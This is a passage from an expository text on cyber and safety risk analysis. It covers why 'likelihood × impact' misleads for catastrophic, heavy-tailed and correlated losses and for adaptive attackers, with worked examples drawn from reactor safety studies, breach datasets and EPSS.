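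The table omits the firm with $50 million because the method fails when a loss would leave a firm with nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so according to the equation the firm would give up everything it owns to escape a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, which no firm does. Logarithmic utility is a convenient assumption for losses that a firm can survive, and a different curve would give different figures. Expected utility gives a sound reason to weight B more heavily than A and a rough idea of how much more, but nobody can look up a company's utility function.

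### Weighting large losses

A cruder method avoids utility functions and simply raises the loss to a power:

weighted risk = p × L^k

Beninson and Lindell report that most authors wanted to give consequences more weight at very low probabilities, and offer p × L^k as an example, where p is the probability or frequency, L is the loss, and k is a number above 1. A loss ten times as large is equally bad if it is ten times as rare when k = 1, but it has to be about 16 times as rare when k = 1.2.

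Because A and B have the same plain product, their weighted risks differ only through the sizes of the losses. B's loss is 10,000 times A's, so B counts 10,000^(k−1) times as much:

| k | Weight of B compared with A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 |

NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the value 1.2 in 1980 as a "risk aversion coefficient" for early deaths in reactor accidents. The committee wanted to give plant owners an incentive to reduce the potential for catastrophe. Raising the number of deaths to this power makes an accident with 10,000 early deaths count as 63,000, so if one happens every 10,000 years, it counts as 6.3 deaths a year instead of one. The committee also proposed spending up to $5 million for each equivalent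 death averted, which would justify about $32 million a year to prevent the rare disaster, compared with $5 million a year to prevent an accident that kills one person every year.

Others kept the plain product. Two engineers at General Atomics, a reactor company, proposed a limit on property damage that treated equal products as equally acceptable, because they thought this suited commercial practice. Their limit was consistent with the most that insurers would then cover, about $300 million for an accident with a likelihood of around 1 in 100,000 a year. The safety goals that the NRC adopted for a trial in 1983 also had no exponent in their cost test, which set the value of a reduction in radiation dose at a flat $1,000 per person-rem, a unit of dose summed over everyone exposed.

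A weighted product is easy to calculate, but its exact weighting is hard to justify. Raising k from 1.2 to 1.5 makes B count a further 16 times as much, and nothing in the data favours either value. The result is no longer in dollars, so a team cannot compare it directly with the price of a safeguard. The score also depends on what the team counts as one event. With k = 1.2, an attack that costs two subsidiaries $50 million each scores 13% less in total if each subsidiary records its loss as a separate event.

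The exponent also gives large losses the same extra weight for every firm, whatever its wealth. It makes B 6.3 times as bad as A, whereas in the utility calculation B was about 2.6 times as bad for a firm with $110 million and only 0.5% worse for one with $10 billion. Extra weight on large losses therefore makes sense for the first firm but is nearly pointless for the second.

### When the plain average is right

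An insurer, like the $10 billion firm, can reasonably use the plain product. Suppose it covers 10,000 firms, each facing risk B independently. It expects ten losses a year, totalling $1 billion, with a standard deviation of $316 million. That is 32% of the mean, the same as for A, so the insurer can treat what would be a rare catastrophe for one firm as a routine expense. If it charges each firm $100,000 and keeps another $1 billion in reserve, it can pay for 20 attacks, and it will face more than 20 in only about one year in 630.

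In his opening chapter to the same 1982 volume, Kunreuther makes a similar point about a fire, which looks staggering to the family concerned but may seem small to a body that deals with many families. Beninson and Lindell likewise accept using the average where events are common. For example, authorities can plan hospital places from the expected number of traffic accidents because the actual number will be close to it.

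Beninson and Lindell thought the expected value useless for very rare events, however, and gave an example from a German reactor study. One possible accident would expose the population to a total of 420 million person-rem, with a probability of 2 in 100 billion per reactor per year. For 25 reactors over 30 years, the expected dose is 6 person-rem and the standard deviation is about 50,000. The actual dose will be either zero or 420 million. They concluded that such an average cannot meaningfully be compared with death rates that actually occur. This seems too strong, because the expected dose is still a correct average and can still be added to other expected doses. But their figures do show that a country with 25 reactors has far too few for the total dose to settle anywhere near the average.

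Pooling also requires the losses to be independent, which is hard to achieve in computer security. If the 10,000 insured firms all run the same program and one flaw in it could bring them all down, the expected loss is still $1 billion a year, but it now comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion bill. The insurer is then in the same position as the original firm.

People within one company can reasonably disagree about whether to minimise expected loss. An investor with small stakes in a thousand companies loses little when one of them fails, and may prefer that its managers minimise expected loss. The managers and staff have only one job each, so they have good reason to want more spent on B. Calling this preference irrational implicitly adopts the investor's point of view.

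### When the losses are lives

Attacks on hospitals or chemical plants can kill people, and the argument from wealth does not carry over to deaths. Each dollar a firm loses matters more than the one before because the firm has fewer left, but it is much less obvious that the thousandth death in a disaster is worse than the first.

Linnerooth-Bayer describes three ways in which 1,000 people might face a risk. Each person has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in every case, and the expected number of deaths is always one, but the spread is very different:

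| Form of the risk | Standard deviation of deaths | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying | 1 | 37% |
| There is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a 1 in 100 chance of dying | 3.2 | 90% |
| There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 die | 32 | 99.9% |

Disliking variation is only one attitude a reasonable person might have toward these risks. Someone who dreads mass death will want to remove the risk in the last row first, but someone who mainly wants a year without any deaths should prefer that risk to the other two.

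The case for the plain average is strongest when lives are at stake. Linnerooth-Bayer cites several writers who hold that officials should save as many people as they can with the money available. If the same budget could prevent either the all-or-nothing disaster or two separate deaths a year, choosing to prevent the disaster would mean one more death a year on average. That choice would also imply that a life is worth more when others are lost with it.

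Linnerooth-Bayer calls this aim laudable but does not think it follows from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which values a risk by what the people exposed to it would pay to avoid it. Those people may care about more than their odds of survival. She separates a dislike of large death tolls from a dislike of sharing a collective fate that nobody can control. An exponent on the number of deaths captures only the dislike of large death tolls, which fits standard theories of rational choice but invites the moral objection. The dislike of a shared fate may be easier to defend morally, although critics often call it irrational.

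### Zeros, floors and caps

Both the plain and the weighted product also give misleading results at the ends of their scales. If a form accepts likelihoods only in whole percentages, B's 0.1% becomes 0%. Because anything multiplied by zero is zero, an attack that would destroy the firm then has an expected loss of $0, and would even if its impact were raised to $100 billion. The zero in NIST's current sample values has the same effect.

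Kaplan and Garrick argued that safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes but can never bring it to zero. They also suggested adding a category to the list of scenarios for all those nobody has thought of, and asking what probability to assign it. Omitting this category in effect assigns it a probability of zero.

The lowest likelihood in NIST's withdrawn 2002 guide is 0.1, so a low likelihood never reduces the score to zero. But the guide caps impact at 100, so an unlikely event that could kill one person scores 10, which is Low, and so does an equally unlikely event that could kill a thousand.

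Adding a lower likelihood level would make the problem worse, even though it would be more accurate. If an agency added a Very Low level and gave it B's true probability of 0.001, a fatal event would score 0.1, because the cap on impact would not change. That score is low enough for the agency to set the event aside without telling management.

Designers who fill in each cell by hand can prevent this. Krisper reproduces the matrix from MIL-STD-882C, the US military safety standard with the fuel-leak example. The matrix rates a catastrophic event as Medium even when it is improbable, and as High when it is remote, the next likelihood level up.

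### Impacts without a limit

Removing the cap creates the opposite problem. Suppose power stations use the firm's software, and a member of the team proposes risk C, in which an attacker exploits the software to black out a continent at a cost of $1 trillion. There are no records of such an event, so the team guesses a chance of one in a million a year. The product is $1 million, ten times that of A or B, so C goes to the top of the list. If the team had guessed one in 100 million, the product would have been $10,000 and C would have come last. The team cannot learn from experience which guess is better, because a century without such an attack is almost certain under both.

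Weighting makes the list even more sensitive to C. With k = 1.2, C counts about 400 times as much as A under the first guess and four times as much under the second. The exponent gives B the weight it deserves, but it also favors the scenarios with the largest imagined losses.

The expected loss can keep growing as a team considers larger losses, even if those losses are less likely. Suppose the yearly chance of losing at least L dollars is 100,000/L, so that a loss of $1 million or more has a 10% chance and a loss of $100 million or more has a 0.1% chance. Each time the team multiplies the largest loss it considers by ten, the expected loss rises by about $230,000, and it never levels off. Beninson and Lindell point out that a straight line on an accident chart can likewise imply an infinite expected consequence unless there is a physical limit. A reactor has such a limit because it cannot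 release more radioactive iodine than the plant contains.

The firm's losses also have a limit, but that limit depends on whose losses the team counts. Owners with limited liability cannot lose more than the $50 million they have in the firm. For them, A has an expected loss of $100,000 a year, B has $50,000 and C has $50, so they would correctly rank the two catastrophes last. The customers and lenders who would bear the other $50 million of B, and everyone who would lose power after C, would rank the three risks differently.

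## When average loss cannot be measured: heavy-tailed cyber losses

In the last hypothetical example, the expected loss rose by about $230,000 each time the team multiplied the largest loss it considered by ten. Real cyber losses often follow a similar pattern, in which a few very large losses make up much of the total. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Even with records of a hundred such losses, a team may have no reliable average to multiply by the frequency.

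### The Pareto distribution

The simplest model of heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution. It has a smallest loss m and a tail exponent a, and the probability that a loss X exceeds an amount x (where x is at least m) is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

If a is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. If a is 0.7, it is only five times as rare, so the tail is heavier. When a is greater than 1, the mean is

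E[X] = a × m/(a − 1)

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of $1,000, the mean loss is $3,000 for an exponent of 1.5, $11,000 for 1.1 and $101,000 for 1.01. When the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is not finite, so frequency times average loss has no finite value either. This happens because each tenfold range of losses adds at least as much to the average as the range below it.

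No real loss is infinite, so the team might set a ceiling C and count anything larger as C. The mean is then finite even when a is below 1:

E[min(X, C)] = m + m × [(C/m)^(1−a) − 1]/(1 − a)

Suppose a is 0.7 and m is $1,000. The mean loss is then about $24,000 with a ceiling of $1 million and about $208,000 with a ceiling of $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in the ceiling roughly doubles the mean. A team with 50 past losses would probably have none above $1 million, so it could not tell from its records which ceiling was right, and its choice of ceiling would determine its estimate of the mean.

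### Why a sample average usually falls short

Suppose the ceiling is $1 billion, so the true mean is $208,000. Only about one loss in 630 exceeds $10 million, but these losses contribute $173,000 of the mean. If a team averages its last 100 losses, there is an 85% chance that none of them is above $10 million. In that case its average will be around $35,000, a sixth of the true mean.

The remaining teams can overestimate their losses, since a single $1 billion loss among the 100 would push the average above $10 million. These errors cancel over a great many teams, so the sample average is statistically unbiased, but most teams will underestimate their losses. They also can't detect the error from their own records, because losses look stable when none of them are huge.

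### What counts of stolen records show

Much of the evidence comes from counts of stolen or exposed personal records, because organisations often have to disclose a breach but seldom publish its cost. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) fitted a Pareto tail to these counts. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) did the same with newer data and allowed for a maximum breach size. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. All three papers used maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed breaches most probable.

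| Study | Sample | Period | Fitted curve | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 956 breaches, mainly in the US | 2000 to November 2008 | Pareto above 70,000 records | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records, in any country | 2007 to April 2015 | Pareto with a maximum | 0.57 in 2007, falling to 0.37 in 2015 |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2,253 US breaches of all sizes | 2005 to September 2015 | Lognormal | None, since the curve is not a Pareto |

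An exponent of 0.7 means that breach size has no finite average. Maillart and Sornette pointed out that the total number of stolen records then grows faster than the number of breaches, even if attackers get no better, because a longer history is more likely to include an enormous breach. When the number of breaches grows tenfold, the total number of stolen records typically grows about 27-fold.

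Wheatley and colleagues found an even heavier tail, but also evidence of a limit. From the 50 largest breaches, they estimated that the biggest possible breach in 2015 was about 200 million records. With that limit, the average is finite, at roughly 6 million records per large breach. They cautioned that the limit might not hold, since Facebook alone had data on 1.4 billion users. With a limit of 1.4 billion, their formula would give an average of about 20 million. In 2017, Yahoo disclosed that a theft in 2013 had affected all three billion of its accounts, 15 times the estimated limit. The theft had happened before the researchers collected their data, but it was not yet public.

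Edwards and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean. Their result differs from those of the other two studies mostly because of the threshold. Maillart and Sornette fitted only breaches above 70,000 records, whereas Edwards and colleagues fitted breaches of all sizes, and their median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records. Edwards and colleagues considered the earlier Pareto tail indistinguishable from the tail of their curve. Near a million records, their curve for malicious breaches falls at the same rate as a Pareto with an exponent of 0.66. The matching exponent passes 1 only at about 60 million records, and very few breaches are large enough to test the curve there.

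A finite mean can still be impossible to measure. The fitted lognormal distribution implies an average of about 680,000 records per malicious breach, more than 200 times the median. Half of that average comes from breaches of more than 147 million records, but the largest breach in the data involved 130 million. The distribution also fits less well above a million records. Even if it is the right distribution, uncertainty about its spread alone means the average could be anywhere from about 400,000 to 1.2 million records.

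Reporting gaps affect all of these results. Wheatley and colleagues had no size for almost 40% of the breaches in their databases, and Edwards and colleagues had none for about half. Missing small breaches has little effect on an estimate of the yearly total. In the data that Wheatley and colleagues used, breaches above 50,000 records were less than 10% of events but accounted for more than 99% of stolen records. Leaving out small breaches makes the frequency too low and the average size too high, and these errors nearly cancel when the two are multiplied, but nothing offsets the error from missing one very large breach.

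### From records to money

A security team needs the average loss in money, but converting the number of breached records into money is uncertain. Edwards and colleagues tried two cost models. One assumes a flat cost of $201 per record, a figure from the Ponemon Institute. The other, by Jacobs, makes cost proportional to the number of records raised to the power 0.7584, so each record costs less in a larger breach. For a breach of 80 million records, the size of the 2015 breach at the health insurer Anthem, the flat rate gives $16 billion and Jacobs's formula gives $2.1 billion. The data behind both models are private, so outsiders cannot easily check which is more accurate.

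The choice of model also changes the tail. Under Jacobs's formula, a tail exponent of 0.7 for records becomes 0.7/0.7584, or 0.92, for cost. The margin of error that Maillart and Sornette reported becomes a range of 0.79 to 1.05. Because an exponent above 1 gives a finite average, the same breaches could have a finite average cost even though they have no finite average size.

Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, avoided the conversion by taking cyber losses from a database of operational losses, which recorded actual costs. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) had earlier found 994 such losses. Eling and Wirfs separated "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks". They fitted an ordinary loss distribution below a threshold and a generalised Pareto distribution above it, a method they also described in *Modelling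 and Management of Cyber Risk* (2015). When the generalised Pareto's shape parameter ξ is positive, very large losses behave like a Pareto with an exponent of 1/ξ, so the mean is finite only if ξ is below 1.

Splitting the losses this way lets a security team calculate a dependable average for everyday losses and treat the extreme ones separately. But *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German organisations* objects that Eling and Wirfs, Edwards and colleagues, and Wheatley and colleagues all relied on public databases that may not represent the organisations they are meant to describe.

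### The newest loss figures

Two recent studies have much more data on financial losses. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents, though most have no recorded loss. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses 69,683 American cyber insurance claims, of which 38,181 have recorded losses. Both studies publish loss percentiles but no tail exponent.

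| Source of losses | Period | Median | Large losses | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute, public records | 2015–2024 | $603,000 | 5% above $32 million | $14 million |
| Cyentia Institute, media reports | 2024 | $28.5 million | 5% above $787 million | Not given |
| Verizon, insurance claims | January 2019 to October 2025 | $83,000 | 10% above $920,000; 2.5% above $5 million | Withheld |

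In the public records, the mean is 23 times the median. A lognormal curve through the median and the 95th percentile would have a mean of about $11 million, so the reported mean of $14 million does not require a heavier tail than a lognormal's. Verizon's percentiles are harder to reconcile with a finite mean. The loss exceeded by 2.5% of claims is more than five times the loss exceeded by 10%. A Pareto curve through those two points has an exponent of 0.82, and any exponent of 1 or less implies an infinite mean. But a lognormal, which has a finite mean, could also pass through both points.

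The median loss in the public records is seven times the median in the insurance claims, and company size does not explain the gap. In Verizon's claims data, the median is $38,000 for firms with revenue below $25 million and $96,000 for firms between $25 million and $250 million. In the Cyentia Institute's public records, the median for firms below $100 million is $357,000. The gap more likely arises because small losses seldom reach the public record with a dollar figure. Verizon's figures are also biased, because they omit claims on which the insurer paid nothing, which removes many small losses, and count only insured losses, which understates large ones.

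A team that takes its impact figure from the news is likely to overestimate the typical loss, because larger incidents are more likely to be reported. For 2024, the median loss was $950,000 in the Cyentia Institute's usual data and $28.5 million among incidents that a news-monitoring service had picked up.

Verizon calculated an average but chose not to publish it, saying only that it has seven figures. Its analysts preferred the median because a few outliers can distort an average, and they did not want the number to circulate on social media. The median is sensible for describing a typical breach, but the study also introduces its subject with the formula "Risk = Likelihood × Impact", and a team that wants an expected loss needs the mean. Multiplying by the median of $83,000 instead would understate the expected loss by a factor of at least 12.

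### Trends that may be noise

Heavy tails also make it hard to tell whether losses are getting worse. The Cyentia Institute estimates that the median loss rose 15-fold between 2008 and 2024, to $2.9 million. The $2.9 million comes from a fitted trend and is about three times the $950,000 that the same study gives for losses in 2024. By contrast, Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that the severity of the insurer's own claims fell by more than 50% in the first half of 2025, and that the number of claims above €1 million fell by about 30%. Allianz attributes this to larger companies' spending on security.

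Both may be right about different groups of companies, but a change over one year or half-year is weak evidence either way. Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches from a model with no trend. In 17.6% of the simulated year-to-year changes, the total number of exposed records rose by 282%. One security company's report had implied that an increase of this size was a real deterioration.

Wheatley and colleagues, unlike Edwards and colleagues, found that large breaches were growing in size. The difference may be because Wheatley and colleagues included breaches outside the United States and looked only at those above 50,000 records. Studies also disagree about frequency. Edwards and colleagues found a constant rate in American data, but Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, found that the frequency of malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades,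 after correcting three large databases for the delay between an incident and its report.

### Losses that arrive together

Organisations that use the same software or supplier can all suffer losses from one failure. In June 2017, attackers hid destructive malware, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread through company networks around the world and made computers unusable. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Xtreme Edition* examines 103 of the largest incidents from 2015 to 2019 and attributes about $3.6 billion of the $18 billion lost in them, nearly 20%, to NotPetya.

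This count is partial because it covers only losses large enough to enter the study. The individual figures are also approximate because, according to Cybersecurity Dive, financial reports often gave only a possible maximum loss. Cybersecurity Dive lists Merck and FedEx, both victims of NotPetya, among five companies in the study with losses above $1 billion.

NotPetya was unusually large, but other incidents have spread similarly. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined 50 of the largest incidents that affected several organisations. The median incident cost $90 million and harmed 31 organisations besides the one where it began, and the largest reached 800. Most often the damage spread through data that one company held for many others.

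As with the two data centres on one river, shared failures leave the sum of expected losses unchanged but make the worst years much worse. Suppose a group has 100 subsidiaries, each with an independent 1 in 50 chance a year of a destructive attack costing $10 million. Now suppose half of that risk is shared, so each subsidiary has a 1 in 100 chance of its own attack, and there is also a 1 in 100 chance that a flaw in shared software wipes out the systems of all 100.

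| | Independent attacks | Half the risk from shared software |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss a year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Average loss in years without a shared failure | $20 million | $10 million |
| Chance of losing $100 million or more in a year | About 1 in 29,000 | Slightly over 1 in 100 |

The group with shared software will usually look safer in its own records. It has a 90% chance of going ten years without a shared failure, and in those years its losses average half the true expected loss. A reserve based on that history would be too small. The $1 billion loss from a shared failure also gives the group a heavier tail than any one subsidiary has.

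### Real losses have limits

No company can lose an infinite amount, so its expected loss is finite, and practitioners can reply that infinite averages are a mathematical curiosity. When the maximum loss is low, the average is also easy to measure. For example, if a stolen laptop is encrypted and its data are backed up, the loss cannot be much more than the price of the laptop, and a few dozen past thefts give a good estimate of the average.

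A cap on losses helps less in estimating the average when it is thousands of times the usual loss. Suppose the losses of the firm worth $50 million follow a Pareto distribution that starts at $1,000, and limited liability caps the owners' losses at $50 million. The owners' average loss per incident is $188,000 if the exponent is 0.6, $83,000 if it is 0.7, and $40,000 if it is 0.8. Maillart and Sornette's margin of error covers that whole range of exponents, so the average is uncertain by a factor of nearly five even when the cap is known exactly.

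Annual revenue is not a safe substitute for the ceiling on losses. In the Cyentia Institute's data, the top 5% of losses exceed the victim's annual revenue. Losses are much smaller relative to revenue in Verizon's insurance claims data, where even among firms with revenue below $25 million, the top 2.5% of losses start at about 7% of revenue. These differences are too large to settle by averaging the two studies. Public records over-represent disasters, while claims leave out uninsured harm and anything above the policy limit.

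An insurance limit keeps the insurer's average loss finite and fairly manageable, because the insurer never pays more than the limit on any policy. The policyholder bears any loss above the limit. According to a study of 5,500 claims by the insurance broker Willis, reported by Insurance Journal (2026), insurance adequately covers more than 95% of average data breach losses. This is reassuring for average losses, but it provides little information about coverage for the rare losses that dominate a heavy-tailed total.

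Policy limits can also make the tail look lighter than it is. In Verizon's data, failures in shared software account for only 2% of claims, but the most expensive 2.5% of those claims exceed $100 million each. These amounts are the policy limits, and the victims' actual losses were higher by an unknown amount. An analyst who fitted a curve to such claims without correcting for the limits would mistake the maximum insurance payout for the maximum loss.

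## Estimating likelihood when an attacker chooses the target

The 1975 reactor study gave no probability for sabotage, although many people had asked for one, because its team found no convincing way to estimate it. The team was willing to judge whether an attack would succeed, but not how often anyone would try. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that a saboteur would find it difficult to cause an accident that harmed many people.

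Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate by counting failures in similar valves, because the timing of those failures does not depend on how much harm they would do. A saboteur, however, may wait until a failure would do the most harm. Rasmussen made this point in 1976, in a passage quoted in the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The reactor study had assumed that failures were "basically random in nature", but Rasmussen considered this "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

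### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security, which deals with both terrorism and natural disasters, has used a version of the product that splits likelihood into two factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat here means the probability or expected frequency of an attack in a stated period. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The destructive attack is attempted in one year out of ten and succeeds one time in five, so the product of all three is again $200,000 a year.

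The formula works well for floods, and forecasters on the Thames may have used it as early as the nineteenth century. The threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, which analysts estimate from decades of measurements and from traces of older floods in the landscape. The vulnerability is the chance that a levee fails under that flow, and the consequence is the resulting damage. According to the National Research Council, such estimates are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more, but analysts can identify the sources of uncertainty and measure it. Floods involve some feedback, since better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain. But a river, unlike an attacker, does not choose a target based on how well it is defended.

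The Council rejected multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence to calculate terrorism risk because terrorists can choose their targets. It accepted that risk depends on all three, but concluded that they are usually not independent in terrorism, and that a choice affecting one changes the others.

The Council also found that the department's own programmes often left out the factors that were hardest to estimate. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which distributed homeland security grants, set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff to assess them all. For most of these grants, it weighted threat at 20% and consequence at 80%. The Council judged that this formula roughly amounted to measuring risk by population, because population dominated the consequence figure. A separate programme for chemical plants appeared to rank sites almost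 entirely by possible casualties.

Where the department did measure vulnerability, the numbers could be hard to interpret. One method scored the fences, gates and guards at a group of sites and averaged the results. In an example with made-up data for central Chicago, new safeguards raised the score from 52.48 to 68.78, which the department's analysts called a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The Council could not tell whether that meant 31% less expected loss, 31% fewer casualties or something else. It also noted that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, the true values could be 63 before and 55 after, so the sites might have become less secure.

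### When vulnerability and consequence are related

Louis Anthony Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula ignores correlations between its factors, that the risks it produces cannot simply be added, and that they do not show how best to divide a budget among defences. The inputs are also subjective and ambiguous.

The objection about correlation follows from a standard result. Let V be the probability that an attack succeeds and C the loss if it does, and suppose both vary from site to site. Then

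E[VC] = E[V] × E[C] + Cov(V, C)

The last term is the covariance, defined as the average of (V − E[V]) × (C − E[C]). This expands to E[VC] − E[V] × E[C], so adding E[V] × E[C] gives the true average, E[VC]. The covariance is positive if the most valuable sites are also the easiest to breach, and negative if they are the best protected.

Suppose an attack is equally likely to hit a company's head office, where a breach costs $10 million, or its branch, where a breach costs $2 million.

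| | Success at head office | Success at branch | Average V × average C | True average loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office poorly protected | 0.9 | 0.1 | $3 million | $4.6 million |
| Head office well protected | 0.1 | 0.9 | $3 million | $1.4 million |

In both rows the average success rate is 0.5 and the average loss is $6 million, so multiplying the averages gives $3 million for both the careless company and the careful one. Multiplying averages can also reverse a ranking. If another company has a success rate of 0.5 and a loss of $4 million at every site, it loses $2 million on average. Because that is below $3 million, it looks safer than the company in the bottom row, even though it loses more.

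A team can avoid this error by multiplying V and C separately for each site before averaging. The National Research Council noted that analysts could in principle multiply probabilities estimated to allow for such dependence. But multiplying this way does not help with an attacker who reacts to the defences. If attackers always chose the site where they could do the most damage, the average loss per attack would be $9 million in the top row and $1.8 million in the bottom one.

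### An attacker who switches targets

Suppose a company expects one attack a year on one of two systems. Each system has a 0.5 chance of a breach if attacked, and a breach of either costs $10 million. If attacks are split evenly between the two, the expected loss is

(0.5 × 0.5 × $10 million) + (0.5 × 0.5 × $10 million) = $5 million a year

The company then hardens one system, so that an attack on it succeeds with probability 0.1. If the attacker is still equally likely to target either system, the expected loss falls to $0.5 million for the hardened system and stays at $2.5 million for the other, a total of $3 million. But an attacker who notices the change can direct every attack at the other system, and the expected loss is then 1 × 0.5 × $10 million, still $5 million.

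| Chance of a breach in each system | Expected loss if attacks stay evenly split | Expected loss if the attacker picks the weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | $3 million | $5 million |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | $3 million | $3 million |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | $1 million | $1 million |

Multiplying likelihood by impact implies that hardening each system saves $2 million. But if the attacker switches to whichever system is still unhardened, hardening the first saves nothing and hardening the second saves $4 million. If each project costs $3 million, a company that evaluates them separately will reject both. That is the right decision when neither system is hardened, because hardening both costs $6 million and saves $4 million. If one system is already hardened, rejecting the other project is a mistake, because it would save $4 million for $3 million.

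The second and third rows have the same calculated expected loss, so if the two plans cost the same, the product gives no reason to choose between them. Cox recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible set of defences, then choosing the defences that leave the smallest loss after that response. Here that means strengthening both systems moderately. The National Research Council cites similar work by Golany and colleagues, who found that the best way to allocate resources can differ between chance events and deliberate attacks.

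Real attackers are not always so flexible. A criminal who emails a million addresses hardly chooses a target at all, and an even split may describe such attacks well. If a fraction s of the attacks on the hardened system move to the other one, the expected loss is $3 million plus s × $2 million, but the team probably cannot measure s. Some attackers may also give up or turn to another company. If every attack on the hardened system disappeared in this way, the company's expected loss would fall to $2.5 million, although another company might bear some of the loss.

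Switching can also increase the expected loss, because attackers care about their own gains and not the victim's losses. Suppose a thief earns the same amount from either system, but a breach of the second costs the company $20 million. With attacks evenly split, the expected loss is $7.5 million. If the company hardens only the first system and the thief switches to the second, the expected loss rises to $10 million.

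Cox's method requires analysts to guess the attacker's aims and knowledge instead of the probabilities of the attacker's actions, and the new guess may be no easier to justify. The attacker's knowledge matters because an attacker who doesn't know which system is weaker can't deliberately choose it. The method is most useful for testing whether a safeguard would still be worth buying if attackers reacted to it.

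The National Research Council recommended that analysts who rely on expert opinion write down their assumptions about attackers' intentions and abilities, record any dissent, and later check how accurate the judgments were. It found the department's process for assessing threats ad hoc because the process depended on which terrorism experts happened to be available.

### What a clean record proves

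A company that has never suffered a destructive attack has some evidence that one is unlikely, but that evidence is usually much weaker than it seems.

If events occur independently at a steady average rate of λ a year, the probability of none in n years is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5% when λn equals −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, or about 3. A record of n years without an event is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any yearly rate up to about

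3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 20 quiet years, the upper limit is 0.15 a year, or one event every six or seven years. At $10 million per attack, that is an expected loss of up to $1.5 million a year, compared with the $200,000 the company calculated from its estimate of one attack in 50 years. The company would need 150 quiet years to rule out, from its own experience, a rate above one attack in 50 years.

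The limit means that if the rate were 0.15 or higher, a run of 20 quiet years would happen no more than 5% of the time. It is not a best estimate of the rate, and it does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.15.

The reactor study had the same problem. Commercial reactors of the type it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, a record the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called significant. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a rate of up to 0.015 melts per reactor-year, or one every 67 reactor-years. The study estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years, a rate about 300 times lower, so nearly all the support for that estimate had to come from the analysis of pumps, valves and operators.

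A company can get a tighter limit by pooling its record with those of similar companies. If 1,000 of them had gone a year without a destructive attack, the limit would be 0.003 a year. This is valid only if the companies face about the same rate of attack and the attacks are independent. Both conditions are doubtful because some attackers prefer certain industries or exploit shared software.

The rule also works only if the company noticed every event. If it detects only half of its intrusions, 20 years without a detected one is consistent with a rate of up to 0.30 a year. The rate must also have been steady, which is the hardest condition to meet when people cause the events, because 20 quiet years may only mean that attackers were busy elsewhere. FIPS 65 instead estimates the likelihood of a fraud that has never happened from the number of people able to commit it, which can also change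 quickly.

### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

Software flaws provide better evidence of likelihood than sabotage does because attackers use the same flaw against many organisations, and security companies can record the attempts. The public list of known flaws, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), had more than 318,000 entries by June 2026. For each entry, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will observe an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

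The model uses about 1,400 signals that change daily, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. They include published attack code, dark web activity, reports on current threats and the official description of each flaw. The model consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It is trained on attack attempts that a small number of security companies have detected on their customers' networks.

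The current version, EPSS 5, dates from 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, an announcement by Empirical Security, which trains the model, reports a test of how well each version ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect ranking 1. On the same data, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, an improvement of 23%.

The 0.633 comes from a test of ranking, so it is not the share of predictions that were correct and cannot show whether the probabilities are accurate. Halving every probability would leave the ranking unchanged but halve any expected loss calculated from them. Empirical Security says it also adjusted version 5 to match the observed frequency of exploitation more closely, but the announcement includes no figure for how close the match is.

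Results for an older version of EPSS are easier to interpret. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that a team using version 3 to fix every flaw with a probability of at least 0.1 would have fixed 80% of the flaws that attackers went on to exploit, and half of its fixes would have been for flaws that were exploited. By comparison, fixing every flaw rated 7 or higher on the usual ten-point severity scale would mean fixing more than half of all published flaws, most of which attackers never use. EPSS therefore helps considerably in deciding what to fix first.

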